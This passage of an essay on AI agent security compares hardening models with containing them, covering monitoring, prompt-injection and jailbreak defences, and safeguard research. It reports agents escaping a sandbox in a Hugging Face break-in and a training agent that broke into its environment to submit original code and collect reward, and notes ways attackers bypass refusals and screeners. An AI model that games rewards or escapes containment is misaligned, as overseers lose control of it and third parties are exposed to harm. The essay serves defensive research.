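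An attacker can study ordinary software on her own computer for as long as she likes, but a hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can see every request. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build a model that refuses exactly the right requests. An investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may also have evidence of the attack that followed. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, however, developers had published very little about how well their monitoring worked.

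Banning users makes imperfect hardening more valuable. In the earlier example of an attack with an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts gave a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the attacker's account after ten attempts, her chance falls to

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 0.096, or about 10 percent

The ability to watch and ban users favours hardening hosted models against jailbreaks, though the benefit depends on how hard it is for a banned attacker to open another account. It helps much less against prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

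Developers lose this advantage when they release a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Some researchers have tried to build open models that resist harmful retraining, but Rando and colleagues report that attacks have broken many of these defences.

Containing an open model is up to whoever runs it. A company that uses one as an email assistant can protect itself against prompt injections and accidents by restricting the model's permissions, just as it would with a hosted model. A criminal who runs the same model will not restrict it, and can remove most of its hardening. The public then depends on defences at the target, such as an email scanner that catches phishing messages.

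## How the evidence bears on research priorities

Most people who draw research priorities from the history of software security want work on both the models and the systems around them, but they disagree about what to do first. That history provides a rough test for their proposals. Developers removed whole classes of bugs only when they had a precise definition of the bug, a way of building software that ruled it out, and a feasible way to move existing software to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three problems and predicts that solving them would prevent a large fraction of attacks on agents. None of these problems yet meets all those conditions.

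### Separating instructions from data

A solution would need a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data, and a proof that a capable model satisfies it. To be useful, the definition must specify which instructions an agent may follow when it finds them in text marked as data, because an agent that followed none of them couldn't learn to use a tool from its manual. Control-flow integrity settles a similar question for ordinary programs, but it relies on their source code, and an agent's task has no source code.

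The other obstacle is enforcement. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a boundary enforced only by the model's training. ASIDE doesn't remove this weakness, because a model can still ignore ASIDE's labels.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would let data influence what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues point to tool descriptions that contain misleading usage examples. The examples contain no commands, but an agent that imitates them may make the wrong request.

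### Policies that match the request

Suppose a user asks an agent to send her accountant this year's invoices but nothing sensitive. A monitor can enforce this only after someone has turned it into exact rules. To show that the rules are right, someone would have to show that they allow exactly the actions her request allows, in every situation the agent could reach.

Nobody can directly check whether the rules match the user's request, because the request is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes three more limited goals. The first is to define each term so that software can test it, for example by specifying which address belongs to the accountant and which files count as sensitive. The second is to restrict how people write requests or rules, so that an imperfect check becomes reliable enough to use. The third is to build a translator that turns requests into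 rules, with a known limit on how far the two can diverge, and that can update the rules as the task changes. Developers who automate this translation now typically have a language model write the rules and don't verify the result.

The rules also have to apply at a level where actions have a clear meaning, and mouse clicks don't have one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the messages the browser sends to websites instead of the agent's clicks. Posting a comment produces a recognisable message whatever the agent clicks. Website developers have to supply information about what these messages do, so the method's value depends on how many of them cooperate.

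Chromium's designers avoided the translation problem in one case by treating the user's choice of a file as permission to upload it. Agent developers could do the same for common actions, for example by having the user pick the accountant from her contacts. This wouldn't work for open-ended tasks, but it doesn't require a breakthrough in interpreting language.

### Labels that spread to everything

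Information flow control depends on tracking which inputs affected an output. Suppose an assistant reads a private calendar, a stranger's web page and a public train timetable, and writes down a departure time. The time came only from the timetable, but the system has to label it as both private and untrusted because the model read all three together. If the assistant saves the time in its notes, anything it writes after reading those notes gets the same labels. As the labels spread, the system must eventually either block nearly everything or ignore them.

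A solution would have to show, with a known error rate, that a particular input did not affect a particular output. One approach replaces all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information passed from input to output. A yes-or-no answer, for example, can reveal at most one bit. Another approach removes or changes an input and measures whether the agent's actions change. With 20 inputs, testing each one alone takes 20 extra runs. But if the same secret appears in two emails, removing only one changes nothing, so combinations have to be tested too, and testing every combination of 20 inputs takes about a million runs. A third approach tries to extract an accurate account of the model's internal computation and track information through it. This depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

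Even with better tracking, someone would have to authorise exceptions, because people sometimes want an agent to disclose a private fact or rely on an outside document. A digital signature can prove who wrote a document but not that its contents are safe.

Agent developers can avoid much of the tracking problem by keeping material from different sources in separate model runs, much as Site Isolation keeps different websites in separate browser processes. CaMeL partly does this. Separate runs use more computation and make it harder to combine the material, but developers can use them now.

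### What developers deploy

The Frontier Model Forum's report on the safeguards its members use or study covers harms beyond attacks on agents. It calls all of these safeguards mitigations, including sandboxes and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

| Approach | Example | Limit the Forum acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capabilities | Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Much of the material has legitimate uses, and users can supply it again |
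| Shaping behaviour | Training the model to refuse | Rephrased requests get through, and retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals |
| Detecting misuse | Having another language model screen requests | Attackers can split a request into harmless-looking parts |
| Controlling access | Verifying users, sandboxing the model | Checks on users can reduce privacy and hinder legitimate research |
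| Helping others defend themselves | Sharing information about threats | Too much detail can help attackers |

The Forum also says that the field has no reliable way to assess how well alignment training works. That is a good reason to fund research on measurement as well as on new training methods. The Forum is less critical of sandboxes, saying that the operating environment still limits the harm a model can do even if other safeguards fail. That holds only while the environment is secure, and the break-in at Hugging Face began when agents escaped theirs.

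### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI responded to that incident with a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The plan suggests that OpenAI considers all four necessary, but it doesn't show how OpenAI ranks them because it doesn't include how much money or staff each will get.

The alignment work starts early in training, with more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, OpenAI wants more reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across many kinds of task. It will also set thresholds for how serious misbehaviour must be before staff contain the model, correct it during training or make changes before the next run. Tests will cover models that OpenAI never releases, including those it uses to teach other models.

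This fits what OpenAI found. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It broke into the environment that held the copy, submitted the original code and was rewarded. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of such loopholes it has observed, but that some still slip through as tasks become more complex. Rescorla's problem applies here, because the number of patched loopholes doesn't show how many remain. The thresholds may help more, since staff can intervene when cheating increases and don't have to find every faulty task first, but they work only if monitors recognise the cheating.

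OpenAI also wants each security goal to have several independent controls. The record supports this as long as the controls don't share a weak point like Artifactory.

### Models designed to be safe

The British government's Alignment Project funds research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes both questions.

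Christodorescu and colleagues suggest, as a long-term idea, building a security policy into the model. Researchers would identify the internal circuit responsible for some ability, and the model would discard that circuit's output whenever the policy forbade the ability. Developers could then change the policy without retraining the model. Researchers would also need to show that no other part of the model could provide the same ability, or the block would be easy to bypass.

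Another proposal is "Scientist AI", from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on one author's dataset, describes it as a non-agentic system that would oversee other AI. Such an overseer might be less likely to pursue its own aims, but an attacker could still use text it reads to mislead it into misjudging an action.

Software history gives a commercial reason for caution about models that are safe by design. If they were much less useful, they would probably sell as poorly as Digital expected its verified VAX kernel to sell, unless buyers or regulators insisted on them.

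### Giving the model an easier job

Hardening and containment can also support each other. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes designing them together, so that the model has to resist manipulation only on narrow tasks with structured inputs. For example, a model that only picks a delivery date from a form can go wrong in far fewer ways than one that can take any action in response to any text. Researchers could then define success precisely, which they have not yet done for language models in general. Of all the proposals, this one best fits the history of exploit mitigation. Chromium's sandboxed image decoder applies the same idea by passing on only plain pixels.

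Some evidence weighs against relying on system controls alone. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested two controls adapted from existing designs, including CaMeL, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model, was the only added defence that measurably helped. Each test of the system controls had only 200 cases, so a success rate near 50 percent would be uncertain by about seven points either way, and the test could have missed a modest benefit. The result also applies only to these adaptations, and MetaSecAlign failed against adaptive attackers. Still, the result shows that adding part of a containment design to an existing agent may achieve very little.

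### Habits from security research

AI researchers have readily adopted the habit of publishing attacks on defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 78 papers on prompt injection, of which 37 presented attacks and 41 defences. Researchers seem to check other kinds of result less often. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which had independent verification. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed it.

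Adaptive testing has spread more slowly. Fourteen of the attack papers used automated search, but Wang and colleagues found that researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten attacks. Tests of learned defences have improved since Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defences. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that containment designs have had much less of this scrutiny. They tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried one handwritten attack on one small model. More such tests should be a high priority, because people trust containment largely for its guarantees,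 and attackers will look for cases the guarantees don't cover.

Researchers will also have to repeat these tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that stronger models can write more complex injections, so a defence that passed last year may fail against a newer attacker.

Most work that measures attackers' effort is on jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute reports hours of expert effort, and Anthropic has reported both hours and numbers of attempts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers are starting to combine such figures with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how much time they would spend.

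An example with invented numbers shows why both are necessary. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 would spend up to one hour on a jailbreak, 90 up to ten hours and ten up to 100 hours. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, all 1,000 succeed. If it takes seven hours, 100 do. Raising the time from two hours to seven stops nobody else, but raising it from seven to fifteen stops another 90. This assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If one of them publishes a method that works for everyone, the time for the rest falls to minutes.

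Security researchers also learned to report deployability as a research result, after slow defences mostly went unused. The team behind Anthropic's classifiers reported how much computation the classifiers used and how much real traffic they refused, as well as how secure they were. Containment research has more work to do on deployability. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs and found that two could protect an existing agent without changing it, one could do so partly, and four required developers to redesign the agent. They conclude, though, that deployment is already solved, at least in prototype, and that the real gap is in evaluation.

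Current defences for AI agents still seem hard to deploy. Wang and colleagues tested eight and found that none combined strong, explainable security with usefulness and speed. Some that restricted the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Most benchmarks also state the whole task in the user's request, which makes defences that ignore everything else look better than they are. Real agents often have to read something, such as a configuration file, before they know what to do. Agents are likely to need the same kind of compatibility work that Site Isolation did.

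### How researchers divide their effort

Nobody appears to have published 2026 figures that separate work on hardening from work on containment. The closest count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racial harm. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about AI safety.

Of these papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability, 422 about attacks on models, 398 about alignment training, 127 about resistance to adversarial inputs, 124 about safeguards and 18 about monitoring. Only two were about AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their overseers.

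Alignment training and resistance to adversarial inputs are both forms of hardening, and together they account for 525 papers. Even if every paper on safeguards and monitoring were about containment, hardening papers would outnumber them by more than three to one. But Silva did not include security conferences, where researchers would probably publish work on sandboxes and reference monitors, so the true gap may be much smaller.

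Other counts use categories that mix the two approaches. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, puts 177 papers in a single category for benchmark datasets and sandboxing environments.

Funding figures don't separate hardening from containment either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $764 million in individual grants up to June 2026, including about $97 million for evaluating models and $1 million for interpretability. It sorts grants by research topic, so a grant for evaluation could support either approach. The Alignment Project's two questions roughly match containment and hardening. AISI says the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, but that total doesn't show how much went to each question.
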